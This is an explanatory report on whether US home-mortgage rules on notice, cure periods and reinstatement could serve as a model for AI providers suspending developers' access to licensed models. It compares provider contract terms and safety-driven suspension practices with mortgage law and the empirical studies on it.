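# Notice, cure periods and reinstatement rights as a model for suspending a developer's access to licensed AI models

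## How access to a licensed model is supplied and withdrawn

Most businesses that build products on the strongest AI models do not own those models. A provider, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, trains the model and runs it on computers it controls. Business customers that build products on the model, called developers, pay for access under a licence. The provider can withdraw a developer's access remotely, and the developer's product may then stop working.

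Under US mortgage law, a home lender must usually warn a borrower who has fallen behind, allow time to catch up, and restore the loan to its earlier terms if the borrower does so. The same procedure might apply when a developer loses access to a licensed AI model. The idea gained practical interest in 2025 and 2026, when Anthropic cut off the coding company Windsurf and the US government later ordered Anthropic to stop supplying two models to foreign nationals. How far the comparison holds depends first on what "access" gives a developer and how a provider or government can withdraw it.

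### Hosted access and downloaded weights

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) arranges the ways of releasing a model along a scale. The scale starts with fully closed models, which outsiders cannot use. It then moves to models that people can use only through an application such as a chatbot, and then to models that other software can send requests to through an application programming interface (API). Some providers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, that is, train it further on their own examples. Towards the other end of the scale, the company publishes the weights for anyone to download.

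Commercial developers who want a closed model generally buy API access. A startup that makes a coding agent or a medical diagnostics tool writes code that sends requests to the model and receives the results (Ramzanali and Wheeler, *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, 2026). Training its own model could cost the startup hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers have few sellers to choose from. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) cites an analysis by the investment firm Menlo Ventures in which Anthropic received 40% of API spending, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%.

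The developer buys responses to individual requests, each of which the provider can answer, delay or refuse. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a company can do while it hosts the model: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. Once someone downloads the weights, the company loses all these powers over that copy.

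A licence can still forbid certain uses of downloaded weights, but the company cannot enforce the ban by cutting off access. Meta's licence terms prohibited military use of its open-weight models, and users allegedly used them that way anyway. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) treats the episode as proof that legal terms give little practical security after release. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops casual users. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that this does not affect copies people have already stored or posted elsewhere.

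A provider can also install a licensed model on the customer's own machines. *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services* (Bridge, Costales and colleagues, 2026), a set of template clauses for companies that buy AI, contains separate licence rights for hosted services, API access and on-premises installations. This separation makes sense for withdrawal too, because a provider that hasn't built in a remote lock needs the customer's cooperation or a court order to stop an installed copy from running.

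A rule about notice and cure therefore matters most where the provider hosts the model, because only a hosting provider can cut off access before anyone has had a chance to object. Open weights also matter as a fallback for a developer who loses a hosted model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the closed frontier by six months to a year. A developer who can accept that gap can switch to an open-weight model, but one whose product depends on the newest capabilities may not be able to.

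### Provider against developer, government against provider

A developer can lose access to a licensed model in two legally distinct ways. In the first, the provider decides to withdraw it. The two businesses have a contract, and the developer is protected mostly by the terms the provider agreed to.

In the second case, a government orders the provider to restrict or withdraw the model, and public law applies. In the United States, that includes the constitutional requirement of due process, which limits how the government may take away something a person is legally entitled to. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider a scheme in which companies would need federal approval before training a model, releasing its weights or selling API access. They think the due-process risk to such a scheme is negligible, but still advise regulators to specify what an AI company is entitled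 to and when that entitlement begins. No such scheme was in force when the government acted in June 2026. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* (2026) describes the United States as having no clear, public process for restricting a privately developed model.

Developers and the people who use their products are not parties to a dispute of this second kind. The June order was addressed to Anthropic. The controls were imposed and lifted through letters between the company and the Commerce Department, with "no notice to or input from the commercial licensees", in the words of *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane. Those customers also could not count on a claim against Anthropic for the interruption. Most agreements with AI providers contain broad provisions that permit suspension for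 regulatory compliance, according to *Who pulls the plug* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A procedure that protected only the provider against the government would not improve the developer's position.

### Suspension, termination and reinstatement

Suspension stops access but leaves the contract or licence in place. Termination ends the contract or licence. Reinstatement restores access on the earlier terms once the developer has fixed the problem.

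Providers use words such as "suspended" and "terminated" loosely. OpenAI separates a warning, which by itself restricts nothing, from a temporary safety suspension and from permanent closure of the account. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeal* refers to "banned" accounts and organisations "on hold", and offers one appeal form to customers who think the company has wrongly suspended or terminated them.

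Suspension and termination look the same to a developer on the day they happen, because its requests fail either way. But after a suspension, the contract, its prices and any customised version of the model can still be in place when access returns, whereas after termination the developer has to apply as a new customer, and the provider may refuse. Even reinstatement is less definite than it is for a loan. A lender can restore the same balance at the same interest rate, but a provider may have retired the model in the meantime or lowered the number of requests it allows. A definition of "earlier terms" would need to cover the model version and the usage limits as well as the price.

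### Steps short of a full cut-off

Because a provider handles every request to its model, it can restrict access in many stages, whereas a mortgage lender has few between a reminder and foreclosure. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts the provider's options into five groups: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often they may use the model, limits on its capabilities or features, limits on permitted uses, and shutdown. The paper is about emergencies in which a model proves dangerous after release, but most of these tools work just as well against a single developer in breach of its terms. A provider could apply them in order of severity as a graduated suspension.

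The mildest step is a warning. OpenAI sorts requests to its GPT-5 models by risk, and an organisation that repeatedly reaches the high-risk thresholds receives an error and a warning email, according to OpenAI's *Safety checks*. Anthropic warns API customers about continuing violations across the whole account, so one bad request should not be enough to trigger a warning.

Next, the provider can slow access by capping the number of requests per hour or by holding back an answer while it runs further checks. OpenAI holds back answers in this way for some requests about cybersecurity and biology. After a series of risky requests, it may check every request from the account for a time, whatever the subject, and new risky activity extends the period. Customers can retry with a faster, weaker model that does not use these checks.

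A provider can also remove one capability and leave the rest. O'Brien and colleagues mention withdrawing the right to fine-tune, filtering out dangerous outputs such as malware or viral genome sequences, and barring the model from using outside tools. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, OpenAI began routing suspicious traffic to an older model that is less capable of cyberattacks. The developer's product keeps working, but less well for some requests.

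A provider can limit a block to one of a developer's users only if it can tell those users apart. OpenAI lets developers attach to each request a code, called a safety identifier, that stands for a user without naming that person. If one user misbehaves, OpenAI can block that code and leave the developer's other customers alone. The codes are optional, but OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that the company may revoke access for the entire organisation if a developer leaves them out. The difficulty of telling users apart arose on a much larger scale in June 2026. The government's order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as requests came in, so it switched the two models off for everyone.

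Losing access to a whole model, present or future, is more serious. Under its biology and chemistry checks, OpenAI can end an organisation's access to GPT-5 specifically. It also approves access to its strongest cybersecurity models one at a time, and approval for one program, Daybreak Blue, does not extend to the more specialised Daybreak Red. A provider that works this way can let a developer keep the models it already uses but refuse it access to the next one. That penalty may be trivial at first but become heavy within a year, because the field moves so fast.

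The last measure is a full cut-off, which O'Brien and colleagues expect to do far more damage downstream than targeted restrictions, since it can break customers' applications and, in some industries, lead to deaths. They recommend that providers agree fallback arrangements with customers beforehand and keep a list of safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, who might retain access when others lose it. Anthropic (2025) reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025. It received about 35,000 appeals and overturned about 1,000 bans, roughly 3% of the appeals. The figures do not show how many of the accounts belonged to developers.

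A less severe measure can be harder to reverse. OpenAI states that it cannot currently undo a block on a single user's code, which is among its narrowest measures. Its suspensions for suspicious cyber activity can affect an entire organisation, but they normally end after seven days.

### Notice, cure and return

The mortgage procedure contains three separate protections, each of which raises a question about model access: what notice the developer must receive before access stops, what chance it must have to cure (put right) the breach, and whether it has a right to regain access if it does. Home lending rules can be exact on these points. One US rule in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) sets a period of 30 days from the date of the notice before the whole loan falls due, and allows the lender to reinstate the loan if the borrower brings the payments up to date.

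Providers already offer some of these protections, but seldom notice, a cure period and reinstatement rights together. In OpenAI's biology and chemistry checks, a developer usually has seven days to stop the offending requests before it loses access to GPT-5, and the published process sets no date for restoring access. In the cybersecurity checks, the suspension itself lasts seven days. An organisation that has not tagged its users may lose access before it has a chance to fix the problem, and access returns because the seven days have passed, not because the developer has fixed anything.

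An appeal cannot replace a chance to cure, because a developer who appeals is arguing that the provider made a mistake, while curing means accepting that there was a breach and fixing it. OpenAI hears appeals but does not guarantee that every case can be successfully appealed. For some violations it "may" also give the customer a stated time to correct the problem, which leaves the decision to the company. OpenAI comes closest to offering reinstatement when a customer has not completed a required identity check, in which case the account may stay disabled until the customer completes it. As with a late mortgage payment, the customer knows exactly what to do, and doing it harms nobody.

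Nobody appears to have proposed the mortgage procedure by name as a rule for access to AI models, though several proposals come close in different ways. Anyone making the comparison has to assemble it from existing rules on home loans, franchises, software contracts and public licences.

Ramzanali and Rajan would forbid private providers to discriminate unjustly among similarly situated customers in price, speed or access. They model the rule on US telecommunications law and write that it would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. Their draft statute would limit the reasons for which a provider may cut a developer off and require providers to publish their policies on denying service. It contains no notice period or right to cure, so it would not guarantee a developer who had broken the rules any time before losing access.

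For government orders, the Atlantic Council commentary calls for published criteria, a notice period before an order takes effect, and a way to appeal or narrow the order. The government would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to congressional committees within 48 hours, and an emergency order would lapse after 30 days unless renewed on new evidence. The commentary does not explicitly call for a cure period, but its criteria would have to distinguish "a patchable bug" from a national-security emergency, and a cure period makes sense for a default that the provider can patch.

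*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explicitly includes cure periods in a scheme for revoking the legal authority of an AI agent, a system that acts on someone's behalf. That scheme applies to the software rather than to a business that has built on it. An older precedent from library licensing is closer to a developer's situation. UC Berkeley's *Notice & Opportunity to Cure Unauthorized Use* recommends a template licence for online library materials that requires the publisher to notify the library promptly of unauthorised use. If the misuse is causing serious and immediate harm, the publisher may temporarily suspend the individual reader responsible, provided it tells the library at once.

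## Home mortgage default in the United States

A mortgage gives a lender a claim on a house as security for a loan. If the borrower stops paying, the lender can foreclose, which means having the house sold and recovering the debt from the proceeds. Between the first missed payment and the sale, the borrower has several chances to keep the house, which become more expensive as time passes. The rules come from the mortgage contract, federal regulation and the law of the state where the house is located.

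Many lenders use the uniform instrument, a standard contract published by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies that buy home loans. Each state has its own version. The current series appeared in July 2021 and replaced forms from 2001, according to Fannie Mae's *2021 Legal Documents News & Updates Archive*, which lists changes to individual states' versions up to September 2026. In the current forms, section 26 covers notice and acceleration and section 20 covers reinstatement. In older loans, and the court cases about them, these subjects are in sections 22 and 19.

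For example, a borrower still owes $300,000 on a house worth $400,000 and pays $2,000 a month. The borrower's equity, the house's value minus the debt, is $100,000. The borrower then misses the payments due on 1 January, 1 February and 1 March.

### From missed payment to notice of default

A single missed payment is already a default, but the servicer, the company that collects the payments, usually sends reminders before a formal notice. Freddie Mac's *Guide Bulletin 2026-G* (2026) has servicers report separately when they send a payment reminder, a solicitation letter or package, and a "breach letter", the formal notice of default. One federal housing rule in the eCFR also requires the lender to contact the borrower in person or by telephone before accelerating the loan, to discuss why the payments stopped and how to cure the default. If the borrower can't be found or won't talk, the lender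 may accelerate the loan anyway, but it must keep a record of its attempts.

Section 26(a) of the uniform instrument sets out the contents of the formal notice. In the Wisconsin version, which the state's housing authority, WHEDA, supplies as WHEDA's *Lender Easy Close Mortgage*, the lender must tell the borrower:

- what the default is;
- what the borrower must do to cure it;
- the date by which the borrower must do so, at least 30 days after the notice unless the law sets another period;
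- that failure to cure may lead to acceleration and the sale of the house;
- that the borrower has a right to reinstate the loan after acceleration; and
- that the borrower may bring a court action to deny the default or raise another defence.

How a borrower can dispute the default depends on the state's foreclosure procedure. Fannie Mae's *Form 3008 Delaware Mortgage* (2022) lets the borrower dispute it within the lender's own case, because lenders in Delaware foreclose through a court. The Wisconsin form gives the lender a power of sale, so a borrower who disputes the default must start a case. A lender in Massachusetts lost a completed foreclosure over this difference in wording.

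Under section 16, a notice sent by first-class mail normally counts as given on the day the lender mails it, so delivery time uses up part of the borrower's thirty days.

Federal law adds a second, longer wait. Under Regulation X, which governs mortgage servicing, a servicer generally cannot make the first legal notice or filing for foreclosure until the loan is more than 120 days delinquent (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *12 CFR § 1024.41* (2024)). This limit is separate from the contract's limit on when the lender can accelerate the loan. Servicers generally send the breach letter at around 90 days of delinquency, so that its 30 days end at about the time when foreclosure becomes possible (Nolo's *What Is an Acceleration Clause?*). In the example, a letter posted on 25 March would give the borrower until at least 24 April, and the servicer could not start foreclosure before 2 May.

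The borrower can use the wait to apply for "loss mitigation", an arrangement such as a repayment plan or a change in the loan's terms. If the borrower submits a complete application before the first foreclosure filing, the servicer cannot file until it has refused every option and any appeal has ended, or until the borrower has turned down its offers or broken an agreement. A complete application that arrives later, but more than 37 days before the sale, holds up the sale in the same way. The servicer must give any appeal against a refusal to modify the loan to staff who did not make the first decision.

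Regulation X gives the borrower a right to a review, but not to a new deal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1024.41* leaves the evaluation to the servicer's discretion. It also describes a short-term repayment plan that a servicer may offer before the application is complete. The plan can cover up to three months of missed payments, repaid over no more than six months. The borrower in the example could clear the $6,000 by paying an extra $1,000 a month for six months, if the servicer agreed.

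These provisions come from the January 2024 edition of the regulation, and the Bureau has been rewriting them. Its July 2024 proposal would start some protections as soon as a borrower asked for help, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB releases mortgage servicing proposal, overhauls loss mitigation framework* (2024). In 2026 the Bureau was planning to issue a final rule in August, but according to Financial Services Perspectives (2026), it was unclear whether the final text would stay close to the proposal.

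### Acceleration and reinstatement

If the borrower has not cured the default by the date in the notice, section 26(b) lets the lender accelerate the loan, which means demanding the whole remaining balance at once. This makes sense for the lender, because a borrower who has missed several payments may well miss more, and the lender would otherwise have to pursue each one as it fell due. But the demand is close to impossible for the borrower to meet. Mondaq's *Foreclosure Part 4* points out that people take out mortgages because they lack the cash to buy a house outright. An unlimited right to call in the loan early would therefore defeat the purpose of borrowing.

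Section 20 of the uniform instrument therefore lets the borrower undo the acceleration. The right normally lasts until five days before the foreclosure sale, or longer if the state's law allows. To reinstate, the borrower must meet four conditions:

- pay everything that would be due if the lender had never accelerated the loan;
- cure any other breach of the mortgage or the loan agreement;
- pay the lender's enforcement costs, including reasonable legal fees and the cost of inspecting and valuing the house; and
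- take any steps the lender reasonably requires to make sure that its rights in the property, and the borrower's duty to pay, continue unchanged.

The lender may require a secure form of payment, such as cash or a cashier's check. It may not raise the interest rate or shorten the loan as a condition of reinstatement, because after reinstatement the contract remains in force "as if no acceleration had occurred".

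In some states, a borrower can reinstate an accelerated loan only if the contract allows it. New York, for example, has no statute granting this right, according to Windels Marx's *Reinstatement of Accelerated Mortgage Loans*. California's Civil Code lets the borrower reinstate until five business days before the foreclosure sale (Justia, *CA Civ Code § 2924c* (2024)). If the lender then postpones the sale by more than five business days, the right revives and runs until five business days before the new date. California law also voids any waiver of this right made when the borrower takes out or renews the loan (Forry Law Group (2019)).

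California also requires the lender to correct the public record after reinstatement. Within 21 days of reinstatement, the lender must sign a notice withdrawing the default and the demand for sale. The trustee, who conducts the sale, must have that notice recorded within 30 days of receiving it and any permitted fees.

A borrower can go to court if the lender wrongly refuses to reinstate the loan. In one California appeal described by Severson & Werson, the lender refused the missed payments even though the borrower had offered them more than five business days before the sale. The court let the borrower sue for wrongful foreclosure without having offered the whole debt. If borrowers had to offer the whole debt before suing, few could enforce the right to reinstate, because few could raise the money.

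Acceleration still has legal effects while the borrower can reverse it. A New York appeals court held in 2020 that a reinstatement clause did not stop a loan from being accelerated when the lender filed for foreclosure (New York Appellate Digest, 2020). The time limit for suing on the debt had therefore started, and the lender's later foreclosure action came too late.

### What each stage costs

The table follows the example into a California foreclosure. It assumes that the borrower makes no further payments, and it leaves out late charges.

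| Date | Stage | What the borrower must pay to keep the house |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | The lender sends the notice of default | $6,000 for three missed payments |
| 24 April | The cure period ends | $8,000, because the April payment is now overdue as well |
| Late July | The lender has accelerated the loan but has not yet sent a notice of sale | $14,000 for seven missed payments, plus permitted costs |
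| Last five business days before the sale | The statutory right to reinstate has ended | About $300,000, plus unpaid interest and costs |

California limits the fees a lender can add in July. On a $300,000 balance, the trustee's or attorney's fee can be up to $1,175 at that stage. The formula allows $300, plus 0.5% of the $100,000 between $50,000 and $150,000, plus 0.25% of the remaining $150,000. The borrower would therefore pay about $15,200, roughly a twentieth of the accelerated debt, plus items such as recording and mailing costs. Without the limit, a lender could charge fees high enough to make the right to reinstate worthless.

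The $100,000 of equity is also at risk. If the house sells for its full value of $400,000, the lender takes its $300,000 plus interest and costs, and the borrower keeps most of the equity. But foreclosure sales often bring in less than ordinary sales. If this one raises $340,000 and costs $10,000, the borrower has $30,000 left after repaying the loan, less any unpaid interest. A borrower who fell behind by $6,000 has then lost the house and at least $70,000 of equity.

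### Sale and redemption

In California, the lender must wait about three months after recording the notice of default before giving notice of a sale. It must record the notice of sale at least 20 days before the sale and, where possible, post a copy on the property (FindHOALaw's *Civil Code Section 2924f*). The borrower may also sell the house privately during this time. In the example, a private sale at $400,000 would pay off the loan and save most of the equity, although the borrower would still have to move.

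Section 26(c) of the Wisconsin form requires the lender to apply the money from a foreclosure sale first to the expenses of the sale and then to the debt. Any excess goes to the clerk of the local court, and the lender has no claim to it, regardless of the borrower's conduct.

Until the sale, the borrower can also redeem the house by paying the whole debt. This ends the loan, whereas reinstatement keeps it going. Redemption is mainly useful to borrowers who can refinance with another lender or find a buyer. Some states also let the former owner buy the house back for a period after the sale, commonly six months in Michigan and Minnesota.

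Wisconsin instead puts the delay between the court's judgment and the sale. Under section 28 of its form, a lender can hold the sale of an owner-occupied home sooner, three months after the judgment, if it gives up its claim against the borrower for any debt the sale doesn't cover.

### Why the law gives borrowers another chance

Under early English mortgages, the borrower transferred land to the lender and got it back by repaying on a fixed day. A borrower who was a day late could lose the land, however small the unpaid sum. From the seventeenth century, the Court of Chancery, which could depart from strict legal rules to prevent unfairness, regularly let late borrowers recover their land by paying the debt with interest and costs. This right became known as the equity of redemption. Lenders then needed a way to end it, and foreclosure was originally a court order that cut off the borrower's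 right to redeem.

The courts also refused to enforce clauses in which borrowers gave up the right in advance, since a person who urgently needs a loan will agree to almost anything. California's ban on waivers follows the same reasoning. The use of "equity" to mean the owner's share of a property's value comes from this older right.

The doctrine is based on a dislike of forfeiture, meaning the loss of something valuable over a much smaller failure. In the example, the borrower could lose a home and tens of thousands of dollars over three late payments. The lender has no good claim to more than repayment with interest, which is what it bargained for.

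It also helps that money can fully repair this kind of default. Once the borrower pays the arrears and the lender's costs, the lender is roughly where it would have been if the payments had arrived on time. Nobody has to judge whether the borrower is sorry or has become more trustworthy. The lender can calculate the sum to the cent, and a court can check it.

Waiting usually costs the lender little. At 6% interest, a $300,000 loan accrues about $9,000 in six months, and a house worth $400,000 easily covers the extra debt. The lender can also inspect the house and add its reasonable costs to the reinstatement sum. The security is weaker if the borrower lets the house decay or if its value falls below the amount owed.

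The contract does not make cure depend on the borrower's equity. Section 20 applies equally to someone who owes $300,000 on a house worth $250,000. Equity explains where the doctrine came from and why losing the house can be so unfair, but the modern right also protects borrowers who have none. This is relevant to software developers, who own no share of the models they license.

Business borrowers get much less protection. Most commercial mortgages contain no right to reinstate after acceleration, according to Windels Marx. Lenders often allow no cure period for a missed payment on a commercial property loan, and those that do may allow ten days or less (Hunton's *Commercial Real Estate Loan Defaults and Remedies*). This is despite the fact that a missed commercial payment is just as easy to make up, and the lender holds a building as security. The difference seems to come from how lawmakers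 and mortgage companies regard the borrower. A family may lose its home under a contract it had little chance to negotiate, while a company can hire a lawyer and bargain for better terms. The home mortgage is therefore a generous model for a contract between two businesses.

### Breaches without a full right to cure

A borrower also cannot simply put right some breaches of a home loan, such as selling the house without the lender's required consent. Section 19 of the uniform instrument then generally lets the lender demand the whole debt. The borrower has at least 30 days to pay it and has no right to reinstate under section 20. The 120-day federal wait does not apply either. The lender chose to lend to a particular person, and a new owner cannot restore that choice by paying on time.

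Money alone may not fix a default under section 12(e). The borrower is in default under that section if someone begins a legal proceeding that, in the lender's judgment, could lead to forfeiture of the house or seriously damage the lender's rights in it. For example, the government might try to seize the house because of a crime. The borrower can cure the default, or reinstate the loan if it has been accelerated, by getting the case dismissed with a ruling that removes the danger. But the lender judges whether the ruling is good enough, which gives the borrower much less certainty than a right to cure that doesn't depend on the lender's judgment.

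Hunton, a law firm, reports that commercial lenders are more willing to waive or extend cure periods for breaches that do not involve money, and more likely to enforce once the borrower stops paying. They may see a late financial report as a nuisance but a missed payment as a sign that the business is failing. So ease of repair alone does not persuade a lender to wait.

States also differ on how many times a borrower may fall behind and catch up. Pennsylvania lets homeowners cure a default up to three times in a calendar year. Illinois generally allows reinstatement under its foreclosure statute only once in five years. Section 20 of the uniform instrument sets no limit, but the borrower must pay the lender's costs each time.

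Under Regulation X, a servicer that has properly reviewed a borrower's complete application for help does not have to review another if the borrower has remained behind ever since. A borrower who catches up and later defaults again can ask for a new review (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau). The rule prevents borrowers from using repeated applications to delay the same foreclosure, without penalizing them for a default they have already cured.

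### When the notice is defective

A lender can offer a proper cure period and still lose the foreclosure because its notice misstated the borrower's rights. In *Pinti v. Emigrant Mortgage* (2015), the highest court in Massachusetts considered a notice sent under the older uniform instrument. The mortgage required the lender to tell the borrowers of their right to bring a court action to dispute the default. Emigrant's notice instead mentioned their right to raise defences in a lawsuit for foreclosure and sale.

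That wording would suit a state where lenders foreclose through the courts. Massachusetts lenders can sell a house without suing, so borrowers who waited for a lawsuit to defend themselves might find the house sold first. The court required strict compliance with the notice terms and held the sale void, even though an outside buyer had bought the property. To avoid unsettling many past sales, it applied the rule to other foreclosures only if the lender sent the notice after the decision.

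The ruling gave lenders a strong reason to check their letters, but it seriously harmed the buyer, who had not written the notice. California's statute prescribes the text of the default notice in detail, including the type size, but a lender's failure to follow those requirements does not undo a sale to a buyer who paid fair value and did not know of the problem.

Strict compliance is also difficult when the contract and state law require different warnings. In *Thompson v. JPMorgan Chase* (2020), the Massachusetts court held that state law overrode the mortgage's requirement to inform the borrower of the right to reinstate after acceleration, according to Locke Lord's *The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court Ends Confusion on Right to Reinstate* (2020). Lenders must still give a correct notice, but they can rely on the state's version where the two conflict.

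### Whether more time helps borrowers

From May 2008, Massachusetts required lenders to give homeowners 90 days to catch up on payments before accelerating the loan. *Do Borrower Rights Improve Borrower Outcomes?* (Gerardi, Lambie-Hanson and Willen, 2013) tested the effect of this longer cure period by comparing what happened to delinquent borrowers in Massachusetts and in neighbouring states without a similar law, before and after the change. This method, called difference-in-differences, is meant to separate the law's effect from changes that affected the whole region, such as falling house prices.

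The paper found that the law lengthened foreclosures but did not improve outcomes for borrowers. It also compared states that require a court's permission to foreclose with states that do not. Borrowers in the court states were no more likely to catch up on payments or get new loan terms. More of them stayed in default for long periods, and the great majority of those eventually lost their homes.

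The likely explanation is that most borrowers who could find the money did so early. Someone who has lost a job may be no better able to pay the $12,000 owed after six months than the $6,000 owed after three. Many borrowers in the comparison states already had 30 days' notice and a right to reinstate under the uniform instrument, so the Massachusetts result is mainly evidence about adding time to an existing right. It is weaker evidence about giving a right to cure to borrowers who would otherwise have none, and it does not show that such a right is useless.

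Later work on the wider effects of foreclosure is partly consistent with this. Mian, Sufi and Trebbi (2015), in *Foreclosures, House Prices, and the Real Economy*, found that from 2007 to 2009, lenders were twice as likely to foreclose on delinquent homeowners in states that did not require them to go to court. The rates converged between 2011 and 2013, which fits the view that court procedures mostly postponed foreclosures. They also estimated that the foreclosures of 2007 to 2009 caused large falls in house prices, home building and consumer demand. A delay may therefore help neighbours if it avoids many forced sales at once, even if it does little for the borrower.

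The clearest evidence on the other side comes from California. In 2008 and 2009 the state required lenders to try to contact borrowers before starting foreclosure, and it imposed a further delay on lenders that lacked an adequate programme for modifying loans. Gabriel, Iacoviello and Lutz (2021), in *A Crisis of Missed Opportunities?*, estimated that these laws prevented 250,000 foreclosures, a reduction of 20%. They also found that the laws increased loan modifications and did little harm to the supply of new mortgages.

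Massachusetts mainly gave borrowers more time to catch up on missed payments, while California made foreclosure slower and more costly for lenders and gave them a reason to offer terms that borrowers could afford. The studies also used different methods and covered housing markets that fell at different speeds, so the design of the laws may not explain the whole difference in results. Still, a longer deadline seems to do little for a borrower who cannot pay, unless the lender must also talk to the borrower and consider another way to resolve the default.

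## Software licences and model contracts

Contracts for access to AI models usually contain a 30-day cure period, the same length as the one in the uniform mortgage instrument. A homeowner stays in the house during those 30 days, but most model contracts let the provider suspend the developer's access before the period ends. The developer may then spend the cure period trying to save a contract that no longer gives it any access.

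### Anthropic's Commercial Terms

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* let business customers use its models, including in products they sell to others. If either party commits a material (serious) breach, the other may terminate the contract by giving 30 days' notice that details the breach. The contract continues if the party at fault cures the breach within that time. The notice takes effect only when the party at fault receives it. This is more generous than the mortgage rule, under which the time normally starts when the lender posts the letter.

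Anthropic may also terminate without cause on 30 days' notice, which makes the right to cure a much weaker protection. A developer could fix a breach on the fifth day and receive a no-cause notice on the sixth. A home lender generally can't call in a loan while the borrower is keeping to its terms, so curing a default may secure the borrower another twenty years in the house, whereas curing a breach secures the developer only about a month of access. Anthropic may terminate immediately if it reasonably believes that the law forbids it to supply the customer.

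Suspension has its own clause, section I.3. Anthropic may suspend some or all of a customer's access if:

- it reasonably believes that its services are under attack or at risk;
- it reasonably believes that the customer, or any of the customer's users, is breaking the law, Anthropic's policies or its ban on building competing products;
- it reasonably believes that supplying the customer is illegal or would materially raise its costs; or
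- another company suspends or ends a service that Anthropic needs to supply the customer.

When it suspends access, Anthropic promises "reasonable efforts" to notify the customer in writing and to resume access as soon as reasonably possible after the cause "is cured, where curable". This is the closest the contract comes to a right of reinstatement. The contract does not require notice before the suspension, limit how long the suspension can last or provide a way to settle whether a problem is curable. Some grounds for suspension are not defaults by the developer, such as a rise in Anthropic's costs, which the developer cannot cure.

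The billing clause allows suspension or termination for late payment and sets no notice period of its own. By contrast, a home mortgage gives the borrower more time for late payment than for any other breach.

### How suspension can bypass the cure period

For example, a developer sells a coding assistant built on Claude, Anthropic's model. On 3 March one of its customers uses the assistant to write malware, and Anthropic notices. Anthropic could send a notice of material breach that day, which would give the developer until 2 April to cure. It could also suspend the developer's whole account on 3 March, because the suspension clause covers violations by any user. If the developer bans the customer on 4 March, it has probably saved the contract, but if its account was suspended, its product won't work until Anthropic is satisfied and restores access.

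Suspension can stop a developer's business within minutes, and it is also easier for Anthropic to justify than termination for breach. To terminate, Anthropic needs an actual material breach, and an arbitrator could later find that none occurred. It can suspend access on a reasonable belief that there is a violation, material or not.

The suspension clause covers most breaches that involve using the model, because one of the sections it refers to requires customers to use the services in compliance with the terms as a whole. A developer could therefore count on 30 days of uninterrupted access only after a few kinds of breach, such as disclosing Anthropic's confidential information or transferring the contract to another company without consent.

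A developer who thinks the suspension was a mistake has weak remedies. Anthropic accepts no liability for losses caused by a suspension under this clause. For most other claims, each side is liable for no more than the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and not for lost profits or the cost of finding a substitute. If a developer paid $200,000 in fees over that period and lost $2 million in sales after a wrongful termination, it could recover at most $200,000, none of it for the lost sales. The parties must try to settle a dispute informally for 45 days before either can start arbitration, but either can still seek an injunction (a court order to act or stop acting).

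### OpenAI, Google and AWS

Other suppliers similarly combine a slow termination clause with a fast suspension clause. The table uses the agreement OpenAI published in May 2025. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' contract terms, records in *OpenAI Business Terms* that a newer version took effect on 1 January 2026, with three corresponding grounds for suspension and the same 12-month limit on liability. Google's row covers Google Cloud, through which businesses can buy access to its Gemini models. The cloud reseller is Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and also sells access to other companies' models, including Anthropic's. Its row follows the customer agreement that AWS (2026) updated in June.

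| Supplier | Grounds for suspension | Notice of suspension | Cure period before termination | Return of access | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reasonable belief in a violation, security risk, legal bar or higher costs; loss of a vendor | Reasonable efforts, with no set time | 30 days | Reasonable efforts after cure, "where curable" | None for suspension; otherwise generally 12 months' fees |
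| OpenAI | Legal requirement, any violation or a "Security Emergency" | Reasonable efforts to warn first, unless it needs to act sooner | 30 days | Reasonable efforts to help restore access once OpenAI verifies the fix | Generally 12 months' payments |
| Google Cloud | Risk, breach, legal or government request, or six months without use | Usually a warning email; possibly none in a security emergency | 30 days, unless Google reasonably finds the breach incurable | Promised in a version for federal buyers | Excludes warranties as far as the law allows |
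| AWS | Risk, material breach, late payment or insolvency | On suspension | 30 days, unless AWS has the right to suspend over a problem that cannot be remedied | No promise in the suspension clause | None for unavailability; otherwise generally 12 months' payments |

OpenAI's terms used to be closer to the mortgage procedure. In an earlier version of its *Business Terms*, OpenAI promised reasonable efforts to give customers "the opportunity to resolve the issue prior to suspension or termination". Those terms also allowed suspension for policy violations only if they were repeated or material. The May 2025 agreement allows suspension for any violation, and OpenAI tries to help the customer mostly after access has stopped. If the problem is a single user's account, though, OpenAI may first ask the customer to suspend that user, and may act itself if the customer is slow.

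The 2025 definition of a "Security Emergency" also extends well beyond security to any use that could reasonably result in liability to OpenAI or infringe someone else's rights, so a copyright complaint might qualify.

One clause in the OpenAI agreement works much like acceleration. Some customers commit to spend a minimum amount over the contract's term, and if the contract terminates, the unpaid part falls due immediately unless the customer terminated because of OpenAI's breach. A developer that loses access for an uncured breach could therefore owe the rest at once, and the agreement contains no right to reinstate like the one in section 20 of the mortgage.

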